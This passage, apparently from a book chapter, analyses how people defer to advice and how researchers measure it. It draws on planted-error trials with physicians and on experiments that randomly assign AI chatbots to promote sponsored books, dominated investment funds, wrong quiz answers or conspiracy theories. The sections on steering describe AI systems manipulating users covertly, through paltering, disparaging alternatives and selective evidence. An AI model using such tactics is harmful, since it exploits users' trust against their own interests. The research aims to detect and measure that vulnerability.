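Questions with known answers can also show whether people follow advice because it is good or out of deference to whoever gives it. Researchers call deference to a machine automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, defines it as accepting automated recommendations while disregarding information that contradicts them, and traces the idea to research on aviation. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review explained the bias in terms of attention. People with a lot on their minds are especially likely to accept a machine's advice without checking it.

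A deferential person passes an invariance test easily, because trust in the source shifts their choices the same way under every presentation. A driver who always follows her satnav will make the same turn whether it gives the distance in yards or metres.

Counting how often a driver follows her satnav doesn't reveal much about whether she checks its directions. If the satnav is always right, a driver who reads the road signs will take the same turns as one who never looks at them. Their turns will differ only when the satnav sends them down a closed road.

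### Giving advice of known quality

In a planted-error test, researchers choose questions with known answers and randomly decide for each person which come with correct advice and which with wrong advice. Each question appears with both kinds of advice across the group, so differences in difficulty cancel out. The wrong advice should match the correct advice in tone, length and confidence, or people may be reacting to its style. Researchers also need to know what people would have answered without advice, so they can either ask for a first answer before giving the advice or include a group that gets none. Asking for a first answer shows each change of mind, but it may make people reluctant to abandon an answer they have already given.

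When the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a homeowner guesses that a roof repair should cost £2,000, an app suggests £4,000, and she settles on £3,500. She has moved £1,500 of the £2,000 gap between her guess and the advice, so she gave the advice a weight of 0.75. Ignoring the advice would be a weight of 0, and adopting it fully would be a weight of 1. The measure is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate, because it divides by the gap between them, which is then very small.

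A high weight isn't a mistake in itself. If the homeowner's errors and the app's are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate mixture of the two gives the advice this weight:

best weight = her error variance / (her error variance + the app's error variance)

Error variance is the average squared error. If the app's typical error is half the size of hers, her variance is four times as large. The best weight for the app's advice is then 0.8, so her weight of 0.75 would be slightly too low. To detect deference, a researcher has to check whether she gives bad advice nearly as much weight as good advice.

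When the answer is a choice, the equivalent measure is the share of correct advice people follow minus the share of wrong advice they follow. This difference is zero both for someone who follows all advice and for someone who follows none, so researchers should report the two shares as well as the difference.

### An adviser who is right 80 percent of the time

Suppose an adviser gives correct advice on 800 of 1,000 questions, each with two possible answers. Two groups each follow 90 percent of the correct advice, but the deferential group also follows 85 percent of the wrong advice, while the selective group follows only 40 percent of it.

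The deferential group follows 720 pieces of correct advice and 170 pieces of wrong advice, or 89 percent overall. It makes a mistake whenever it rejects correct advice (80 times) or follows wrong advice (170 times), so 25 percent of its final answers are wrong. The selective group follows 720 correct pieces and 80 wrong ones, or 80 percent, and gets 16 percent of its answers wrong. The table also includes a haphazard group, which follows 80 percent of the correct advice and 80 percent of the wrong advice.

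| Group | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | All advice followed | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferential | 90% | 85% | 89% | 25% |
| Selective | 90% | 40% | 80% | 16% |
| Haphazard | 80% | 80% | 80% | 32% |

The selective and haphazard groups follow advice equally often, but the haphazard group makes twice as many mistakes. A researcher who recorded only how often people followed advice could not tell the two groups apart.

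A comparison with people who got no advice could also be misleading. If people working alone are wrong 40 percent of the time, the adviser helps all three groups. The danger to the deferential group appears when the advice gets worse. If the adviser is right only half the time and people's habits stay the same, the deferential group gets 47.5 percent of its answers wrong and the selective group gets 25 percent wrong.

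### Wrong answers from a chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested 1,372 people on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

In the first experiment, 121 participants worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The chatbot gave the correct answer to some questions and confidently gave the tempting wrong answer to others, at random. People working alone got 45.8 percent right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0 percent right when it was correct and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. They opened the chat on about half the questions. If the wrong answers had no effect on questions where the chat stayed closed, they lowered accuracy by about 27 points on questions where people opened it.

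The next table shows how often people followed the chatbot once they had opened it, in all three experiments.

| Experiment and condition | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| 2, 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
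| 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

The difference between the two gaps in the second experiment was not statistically significant. In the third, paying people for correct answers and telling them after each question whether they were right made them much more selective. If the chatbot had given equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the overall rate of following would have fallen only from about 84 to 75 percent, which would not have shown most of the improvement. Wrong advice still lowered accuracy, as participants with payment and feedback got 45.5 percent right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2 percent on a question they answered without it.

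These rates of following the chatbot overstate its influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. The comparison with people working alone doesn't have this problem.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, using questions that a language model almost always got wrong. Their five experiments had 3,132 participants, who could always decline to answer. In one experiment with 812 people, when no money was at stake, participants without AI were right 28 percent of the time and those with access to it were right 10 percent of the time. Access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale and reduced the share of questions that people declined to answer from 17 percent to 1 percent.

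This is clear evidence of harm, but the experiments can't measure how well people told good advice from bad, because nearly all the advice was wrong. A participant who trusted the model on everything and one who trusted it only on films would have looked the same in the results.

#### Whether people learn whom to trust

People may become more selective as they get to know an adviser. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss five science and reasoning questions with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's first answer.

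The students learned to distrust a bad assistant only when the researchers told them the right answer after each conversation. With this feedback, a consistently correct assistant persuaded people 67 percent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 percent. Without it, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, and the researchers found no reliable advantage for the assistant with the better record. A test that gives people feedback therefore measures how they behave when they regularly find out that their adviser was wrong, and users who rarely find out may be much more deferential.

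An assistant's good record also left students open to exploitation. The first experiment had 123 students and saved the question each was least sure about for the last conversation. In that conversation, 24 students who had heard four correct answers heard an argument for a false one, and 96 percent of them adopted it. Even with feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 61 percent of its students in the last conversation, though about 40 percent would have been expected to switch by chance because they were so unsure. The students rated the bad assistant as often wrong, but thought honest error and deliberate misleading were about equally likely.

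### Physicians and wrong diagnoses

Expertise and training don't eliminate deference to planted errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. The other half got recommendations without errors. Diagnostic scores averaged 73.3 percent in the group with errors and 84.9 percent in the group without them. The adjusted difference was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of physicians in each group chose to consult ChatGPT.

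The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that physicians did worse with flawed recommendations than with correct ones, but not that they did worse than they would have done alone.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six cases, again with errors planted in three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A higher score could come from rejecting more wrong recommendations or accepting more correct ones, so a study of deference should report each separately.

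In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured separately how often physicians accepted correct advice and how often they resisted wrong advice. Forty-six physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Physicians who had been wrong switched to the model's answer 64.3 percent of the time when it was right, and those who had been right kept their answer 64.6 percent of the time when the model was wrong. Both rates exclude cases where the model agreed with the physician's first answer, because those cases can't be used to tell whether the physician defers to it.

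Cited sources seem to have made a large difference. When physicians judged that at least one source supported a wrong answer, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they judged that none did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign sources to answers. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been readier to see support for it. But the result suggests that deference could be exploited by citing genuine articles that seem to support a wrong answer, which may be more dangerous than citing none. An auditor who checked only that the sources were real could miss this.

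Two randomised studies did include physicians without AI. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Those who saw a language model's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI. A diagnosis alone or a ranked list of five diagnoses produced no significant gain. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, compared 260 consultations between 13 physicians and simulated patients, with and without an AI assistant. Physicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 percent of assisted consultations and 62.3 percent of unassisted ones. One of the study's three affiliations is the company that makes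 the assistant.

The models in both studies made errors of their own, and physicians sometimes agreed with them, but average accuracy didn't fall. An adviser can therefore improve decisions overall while some people are harmed by trusting it.

### Changing only the name on the advice

Researchers can also keep the advice fixed and change who appears to be giving it, which extends the invariance test from wording to authority. If everyone sees the same name, the test can't detect the influence of trust in the source. Varying the name lets researchers measure some of that influence.

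*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) describes such a design for financial advice written in the style of an AI system, an expert or an online community. Some participants saw each piece with its correct label, some with a wrong label and some with none. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), which covers the same three styles, people rated AI-style advice 0.47 standard deviations higher for both overall quality and fit to the situation when it carried an "Expert" label than when it had no label. The label made comparatively little difference to ratings of expert-style advice.

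The text also affected ratings, since people found expert-style advice more readable and less misleading than AI-style advice when both were labeled "AI". But people may not act on advice they rate highly. Label effects also vary between settings. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal disputes, attributing a reply to a human or an AI system made no significant difference to people's judgments.

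A test that varies the source's label, like one that varies the wording, misses deference that is the same in every version. If people defer equally to "your doctor" and "a medical AI", swapping one name for the other doesn't change their choices, so the test detects none of that deference. Including a source that nobody has reason to trust, or no source, would reveal more of it.

Responding to a label is also harder to call a mistake. A survival rate and the matching death rate carry the same information, but the label "Expert" is some evidence of how likely the advice is to be right. Researchers can control for this by choosing sources with equal accuracy records and showing participants those records. If people still prefer the expert, they are responding to the label itself. The next section covers labels that reveal an adviser's interests, such as "Sponsored".

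The same accuracy can be described in different ways. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which 175 students played clinicians and classified tissue samples with help from an AI system. Some were told that it was "80% correct", others that it was "20% wrong", and the rest got no figure. The two descriptions are equivalent, but the study found that warning people about error made them less likely to adopt the AI's bias. An invariance test would detect this sensitivity to wording, but it wouldn't show how much trust an adviser with that record deserves.

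Combining labels with planted errors gives a better idea of whether a label helps people. Suppose that adding a famous hospital's name to advice makes people follow correct advice 90 percent of the time instead of 70, and wrong advice 60 percent of the time instead of 40. People are no better at telling the two apart, since the gap is 30 points either way. If each question has two answers and the advice is right 80 percent of the time, the name still reduces final errors from 32 to 20 percent. If the advice is right only 40 percent of the time, errors rise from 36 to 40 percent. In this example, the name reduces errors only if the advice is right more than half the time.

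### When deference is reasonable

Deferring to a good adviser is often sensible. In the example with 1,000 questions, the deferential group got 25 percent wrong, but it would have got only 20 percent wrong by following all the advice. It rejected 110 pieces of advice, and 80 of them were correct. When each question has two possible answers, rejecting advice improves accuracy only if more than half of the rejected advice is wrong. The selective group met that standard because 120 of the 200 pieces it rejected were wrong.

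Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that following AI advice is usually rational. They argue that their experiments avoid this objection because the advice was nearly always wrong, so participants who followed it were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. But the participants did not know the advice was wrong, and it was reasonable for those who had found AI systems reliable on other subjects to follow it.

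A more convincing result comes from another of their experiments, with 843 people. Those with access to AI asked for its advice less often when correct answers earned money and wrong ones cost money, and their share of correct answers rose from 11 to 16 percent. The same incentives did not significantly change accuracy among people without AI. So at least some of the deference came from a lack of effort rather than a considered judgment that the AI was reliable.

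An adviser can exploit deference that is reasonable on average. A doctor might be right about 99 prescriptions and sell the same patients one useless supplement. They would be foolish to stop trusting her altogether, and a test with errors placed at random might suggest that their trust serves them well. A more revealing test would plant errors where the adviser stands to gain, such as a recommendation for her own supplement, and compare them with equally bad recommendations that earn her nothing. If patients reject the recommendations that profit her less often than the others, they are deferring to her most on the advice they most need to question.

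Such a test measures how vulnerable people are, and somebody still has to find out whether the real adviser takes advantage of it.

### Planted errors and real ones

Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. A researcher can attach a wrong diagnosis to any case, including an easy one, but an AI system makes most of its mistakes on cases that are hard for it and perhaps for people too. In the simulated consultations, Cusacovich and colleagues recorded what the assistant would have suggested even when physicians couldn't see it. When its suggestion was wrong, physicians agreed with it in 55.8 percent of consultations if they could see it and 38.8 percent if they couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant. Much of the apparent deference could therefore have been physicians independently making the same mistake as the software.

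Studies that leave a model's own errors in place give mixed results. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning gave the same diagnosis as the model in 30 percent of the cases where it was wrong. Those who saw a ranked list did so in 63 to 80 percent of such cases, depending on whether the model's explanation was correct. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 physicians diagnosed five cases each before and after seeing a language model's suggestions. The suggestions helped less experienced physicians, but when the model missed the right diagnosis, physicians' performance often stayed the same or got worse.

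How often errors occur may matter as much as what they look like. Physicians may become suspicious if they find that half of an AI's recommendations are wrong, and may stop checking if they rarely see an error. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the least experienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced.

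Waiting for natural errors is often impractical. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reported a trial of a pathology system with only 120 wrong predictions in 5,264 observations. At that rate, collecting 200 wrong predictions would take almost 8,800 observations. Harm from a pathologist adopting a wrong prediction was rarer still, occurring in only 12 observations.

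A good compromise is to collect an adviser's real mistakes and show them more often than they naturally occur. The researcher can then estimate how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice, and weight the two rates by the adviser's actual accuracy. This still assumes that people would be just as careful if errors were rarer, so it helps to run part of the test at a realistic error rate.

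### Decisions without a known answer

Researchers can plant an error only if they know which advice is wrong. They cannot be certain that advice to leave a job or end a friendship is wrong, and results from puzzles may not apply to such decisions, for the same reason that calibration on one subject may not carry over to another.

Dominated options offer a partial solution. Two pension funds might hold the same shares and differ only in their fees, with one charging 0.1 percent a year and the other 1 percent. Advice to choose the more expensive fund is wrong for every saver, even though nobody knows how much risk a particular saver should take. A researcher could plant that advice among sensible recommendations and count how many savers follow it, without deciding what kind of retirement anyone should have.

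The dominated option must not be too obviously worse, or even deferential people will notice. Tversky and Kahneman's paired gambles misled people only when they had to combine the gambles themselves. An adviser's influence is easiest to measure when people can find the mistake by checking but might otherwise miss it. However, savers who reject the more expensive fund might still accept an adviser's word on how much risk to take, and the test can't detect exploitation in that choice.

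## Changing what the adviser wants

A salesman passes an invariance test if he sells as many warranties with one leaflet as with another. Suppose his shop splits its sales staff at random, paying half of them for every warranty they sell and the other half for every customer they talk out of one. If customers buy far more warranties from the staff paid to sell them, their choices depend on the shop's pay scheme rather than the merits of the warranty.

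This kind of test keeps the decision the same and randomly assigns the adviser's goal. It is easy to run on an AI system, because researchers can change the system's goal with a sentence of instructions. The test detects persuasion that works equally well however the options are presented, and researchers don't need to know which option is best.

### Steering

Part of x, the influence that a fair account of the facts doesn't explain, reverses when the adviser's goal reverses. Call this part g, for steering. The rest, c, stays the same whatever the adviser wants. If v is again the customer's own leaning and i the effect of a fair account, then:

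log-odds of buying when the salesman wants a sale = v + i + c + g

log-odds of buying when he wants to prevent one = v + i + c − g

The difference is 2g. Comparing leaflets cancelled the salesman's influence, while comparing goals cancels the customer's own leaning and the facts about the warranty.

Suppose v = −0.4, g = 1.2, and i and c are zero. Then 69 percent of customers buy from a salesman who wants a sale, and 17 percent buy from one who wants to prevent one. If a fair account of breakdown rates favours the warranty, with i at 0.6, the shares rise to 80 and 27 percent, but the difference in log-odds between the two salesmen is still 2.4.

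At least 52 of every 100 customers in the first example would buy from one salesman and refuse the other. Unless buying and refusing are equally good for such a customer, one of the two is a mistake. So the researcher knows that steering can lead these customers into mistakes, but not which choice is the mistake for any of them.

The martingale test of one-sided advice has a weakness, since people's beliefs may have needed correcting. Random assignment also addresses this problem, because a goal chosen by coin toss is no more likely to agree with the truth than to conflict with it.

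Changing the adviser's goal does not reveal exploitation that stays the same under both goals. For example, a salesman might frighten customers about breakdowns whatever he is paid to sell, which pushes them towards the warranty even when he isn't paid to sell it. Similarly, a chatbot that flatters investors whichever of two funds it is promoting makes them overconfident in both cases.

### Sponsored books

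In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) varied the adviser's goal by randomly choosing which products to sponsor. They asked 2,012 American ebook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles with an average price of $7.40. Some readers used an ordinary search engine, and others told a chatbot running on one of five leading models what they were looking for. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it received the five closest matches, and the software marked one of them at random as sponsored. The search engine marked two of every ten results as sponsored.

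A sponsored book was therefore no more likely than the others to suit the reader, and someone whom sponsorship didn't influence would pick one about 20 percent of the time. The researchers could measure steering without knowing anyone's taste in books.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
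| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Replacing the search engine with a chatbot did not significantly change the share of people choosing sponsored books when the chatbot described every book neutrally. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised that share by 34 percentage points, with no significant difference among the five models.

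The detection score is the percentage of the books people named as promoted that really were promoted, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias. It was low mainly because most people noticed none. Only 22.3 percent of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but those who did were right about which books it favoured 80 percent of the time.

The models rarely lied. Fabrications were only 3 points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of other books. More often, the models gushed about the sponsored book and described its rivals flatly or with caveats, much as the models in *JANUS* slanted their summaries through wording. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot disparaged the alternatives, but Salvi and colleagues did not randomly assign these tactics, so they can't say which of them caused the choice.

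Hiding the persuasion made it weaker. When the researchers told the models to be subtle, sponsored descriptions were only 29 words longer than the others on average, compared with 67 before. The covert chatbot kept about 40 percent of the openly persuasive one's advantage over neutral descriptions. A company that wants to avoid detection would therefore have to give up some sales, at least with these models.

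The experiment shows how models can persuade on a seller's behalf when instructed to, but it doesn't show how they behave by default. The chatbot without instructions to persuade described sponsored and unsponsored books in almost the same language. To study default behaviour, researchers would have to tell a model which products earn a commission, without asking it to promote them, and see whether its recommendations changed.

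#### Keeping the book or taking a dollar

It is harder to tell whether the steering did any harm. After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1. Between 30 and 39 percent kept it, and the conditions did not differ significantly. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had convinced participants, since people who had merely given in would have taken the money.

However, people made this second choice soon after talking to the chatbot, so it may only reflect the same persuasion. Most people in every condition also gave up their book for a dollar, which suggests they had little to lose by choosing the wrong one.

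The researchers then told participants which books had been sponsored and let them choose again between the book and the dollar. In the three persuasion conditions, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or about one in seven of those who had kept it. It also fell by 3.2 points among people whose chatbot had described every book neutrally, so persuasion may explain only about 2 of the 5 points. Irritation at learning about hidden advertising could explain the rest, though it doesn't easily explain why people who had seen the warning and the labels changed their minds just as often.

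### When one option is worse for everyone

A reader steered from one suitable novel to another may lose nothing, so a change in choices does not by itself show harm. A dominated option is worse than another available option, whatever a person's tastes or appetite for risk. If changing the adviser's goal makes more people choose a dominated option, the adviser has set back those people's aims.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, built such a choice from two investment funds. Participants first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. The units converted into real money, at 400 to the pound. Participants then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and took 9 percent of the final value, while Provider B charged 6 units and took 3 percent. For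 someone who invests x units each period:

final value with A = (x − 2) × 0.91 × growth

final value with B = (x − 6) × 0.97 × growth

Growth depends only on the index, so it is the same for both providers. At 45 units, the first two terms multiply to 39.1 for A and 37.8 for B, so A pays 3.4 percent more whether the market rises or falls. At 100 units, they multiply to 89.2 and 91.2, so B pays 2.2 percent more. The two would pay the same at about 66.7 units. Participants could invest only whole units and chose an amount before seeing the exact fees, so each of them faced one fund that dominated the other.

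A random draw then decided which provider the adviser would promote. Some participants consulted a chatbot presented as neutral, and others the same chatbot presented as their bank's. Human advisers, some of whom said they worked in finance, earned £2.50 if the investor chose the provider they promoted. The table shows the share of investors who chose the better fund.

| Adviser | Promotes the better fund | Promotes the dominated fund | Gap in points |
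|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 |
| Layperson | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 |
| Professional | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 |

Without advice, 63.7 percent chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot could raise that share by more than 20 points or cut it by almost 30, depending on which fund the researchers had told it to promote. Professionals promoting the dominated fund reduced the share nearly as much as the chatbots did, but this comparison is imprecise because only 200 investors consulted a professional.

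When Greubel and colleagues asked the chatbot's underlying model to identify the better fund, with no provider to promote, it was right in 99 percent of 1,000 trials, so honest error is not the main explanation for the chatbot's bad advice. A test with planted errors could not show this, because the researchers choose the errors themselves.

If half the chatbots promote one fund and half promote the other, about 61 percent of investors choose the better fund. Comparing only this overall figure with that of the no-advice group would therefore hide most of the chatbots' influence.

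Bad advice swayed even the group that chose well without it. Among people who invested at least 67 units, 87.7 percent chose the better fund without advice, but only 48.4 percent did so when the neutral chatbot promoted the dominated one. Among those who invested less, only 28.1 percent chose the better fund without advice, and this group gained most from good advice. They may have focused on the management fee, which was lower for the provider that was worse for them.

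This experiment comes close to meeting the full definition of exploitation. The chatbot's goal cost investors money they had come to earn. Many people have trouble combining two fees, a known weakness that the chatbot could exploit. Each fund charged less than the other on one of the two fees, so an adviser could praise either fund without making a false claim.

But the sums were small. Participants earned £4.46 on average, including a fixed payment of £2.50, and the worse fund cost them only a few percent of their investment. People might check the arithmetic more carefully with their own savings. However, fees on real funds add up over decades, and real funds are usually harder to compare than these two.

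### Quizzes and hypothetical dilemmas

Researchers can also use quiz questions to test whether steering does harm. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid 888 people for correct answers to ten questions with two options each. Some worked alone, and the rest chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money by persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

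People working alone got 70.2 percent right. Claude raised this to 82.4 percent when it argued for the right answers and lowered it to 55.1 percent when it argued for the wrong ones. Paid humans had smaller effects, raising accuracy to 78.0 percent and lowering it to 62.4 percent.

The test resembles one with planted errors, except that the adviser argues as well as it can for the wrong answer. This makes it closer to real exploitation, which also comes with an argument. Liu and colleagues told participants that their partner's input might or might not be helpful, so the persuasion worked even on people who had some reason to be cautious.

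People became more cautious with Claude over the ten questions. The share who followed it fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question when it argued for wrong answers, but did not fall significantly when it argued for right ones. Participants who knew a right answer and stayed at least 80 percent sure of it while Claude argued against it followed Claude less often afterwards.

When no option is clearly dominated and no answer is clearly correct, the evidence of harm depends on how the researchers rank the options. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical financial or emotional problems, each with one option the researchers considered best and three they considered harmful. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI agent that either tried to help them or secretly tried to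 steer them towards a harmful option.

In emotional problems, people shifted towards a harmful option in 42.3 percent of cases when the agent had a hidden aim, compared with 12.8 percent when it was trying to help. Harmful shifts were also more common with a hidden aim in financial problems, although the paper gives two sets of figures. The abstract reports 62.3 and 35.8 percent, and the main text reports 61.4 and 28.3 percent. A hidden aim was enough to increase harmful shifts, and giving the agent a list of established manipulation tactics did not increase them further.

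These differences combine the effect of the agent's hidden aim with the effect of missing out on good advice. A group without advice would have separated the two. The ranking is also disputable for emotional problems, where the researchers classed venting one's feelings as harmful. Someone who vents after a quarrel may have reasons that the researchers didn't consider, whereas nobody has a reason to prefer the fund that pays less in every market.

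It would have been hard to tell from people's opinions of the agents which ones had a hidden aim. In financial problems, 86.8 percent of those who talked to the simpler agent with a hidden aim found it helpful, compared with 97.5 percent of those who talked to the agent that was trying to help.

### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

Researchers have also assigned goals at random to study beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Participants then discussed the theory with GPT-4o, which was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. Before and after the conversation, they rated how likely the theory was to be true, from 0 to 100. The analysis included only people whose first rating was between 25 and 75.

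| GPT-4o version | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, with instructions to use only true claims | +4.8 | −11.2 |

In the first two experiments, the strength of the model's effect did not differ significantly between arguing for a theory and arguing against it, and the developer's safeguards did little to stop the model from promoting a theory. Participants in the first experiment rated the model's arguments as stronger when it argued for a theory, and their trust in AI also grew more. An adviser's popularity with users is therefore not evidence that it is telling them the truth.

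The instruction to use only true claims cut the model's power to promote conspiracy theories by more than half and barely affected its power to argue against them. Part of the reason is that in about 15 percent of the conversations where the model was told to support a theory, it didn't do so. In these conversations, it often began by supporting the theory and then argued against it as it set out the facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the remaining conversations, the averages imply a rise of about 8 points, still less than the fall among comparable people who heard the case against their theory.

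The model produced that 8-point rise by presenting evidence selectively, while mostly avoiding falsehoods. Another AI system checked its claims and gave them an average accuracy of 90 out of 100 when the model argued for a theory and 91 when it argued against. The model emphasised suggestive facts and left out their context, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. Instructing a model to be truthful therefore limits the damage but doesn't remove it.

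#### Undoing the persuasion

Everyone the model had encouraged to believe a theory then learned that the AI might have misled them. They had a second conversation, in which an AI corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 17.7 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In the second, it fell by 14.6 points, ending 3.2 points below that level.

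This is reassuring for the participants, but it doesn't show that they had returned to their own judgment. The second conversation was also persuasion, this time against the theory, and it left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. Costello and colleagues also gave the correction straight away. Outside an experiment, people may go months without hearing a correction, and nobody will have a list of the false claims they heard.

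### Whether equal pull is a sign of exploitation

Several of these advisers shifted people's choices about as strongly towards the worse option as towards the better one. In log-odds, which account for how much room people had to move, Claude's effect on the quiz was 0.69 when it argued for right answers and 0.65 when it argued for wrong ones. In the fund experiment, the neutral chatbot's effect was 1.36 towards the better fund and 1.21 towards the dominated one. But in a second quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, with partly different questions, DeepSeek v3 had a larger effect towards wrong answers (0.80) than towards right ones (0.51).

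An adviser that is just as convincing when it is wrong might seem to be exploiting people, because they can't be responding to the truth of what it says. When a coin toss decides which side a chatbot argues, and it argues equally well for either, its case has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it shouldn't change the listener's belief. Yet that belief moves by 12 points or more.

A defender of persuasion can reply that changing people's minds with evidence is legitimate, even when the evidence is one-sided. A prosecutor and a defence barrister may each move a jury equally far with honest evidence, and neither is exploiting the jurors. It is also reasonable for someone who knows little about a subject to move towards one side after hearing good arguments for it. Costello and colleagues chose people who were unsure, so an honest case for either side could have moved them about as far.

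But jurors know what each barrister wants, and they hear both. The people in these experiments heard one side and did not know it had been chosen at random. The reply is therefore a better defence of their reasoning than of the adviser, who can rely on their selection neglect.

#### Whether people respond to the quality of evidence

The reply also assumes that people give more weight to better evidence. Two large studies cast doubt on this. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with an AI system that tried to persuade them. They tested 19 models and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims.

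The models were most persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Across the different instructions, opinions moved about 0.3 points more for each additional factual claim in a conversation. But the models became less accurate as they made more claims. For one version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

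False claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims rather than the source of the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. They also generated at least a dozen replies at each turn and sent the one that another model predicted would be most persuasive. With openly available models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, though nobody had asked for falsehoods. A developer who optimises for persuasion can therefore make a system more misleading without intending to.

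*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human experts in conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems moved political opinions 4.6 points further than debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its advantage disappeared.

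People in that study could barely tell when a persuader was inaccurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

It is still reasonable to believe claims one can't check if most of them are true, and in the 2025 study 81 percent were. But it is a mistake to judge how strong a case is by the number of claims. A model that can recall facts for either side of most questions can produce 37 claims for whichever side it is on, like a sender with fifty balls in the urn game. The number of claims is therefore better evidence of how much the model can recall than of what is true.

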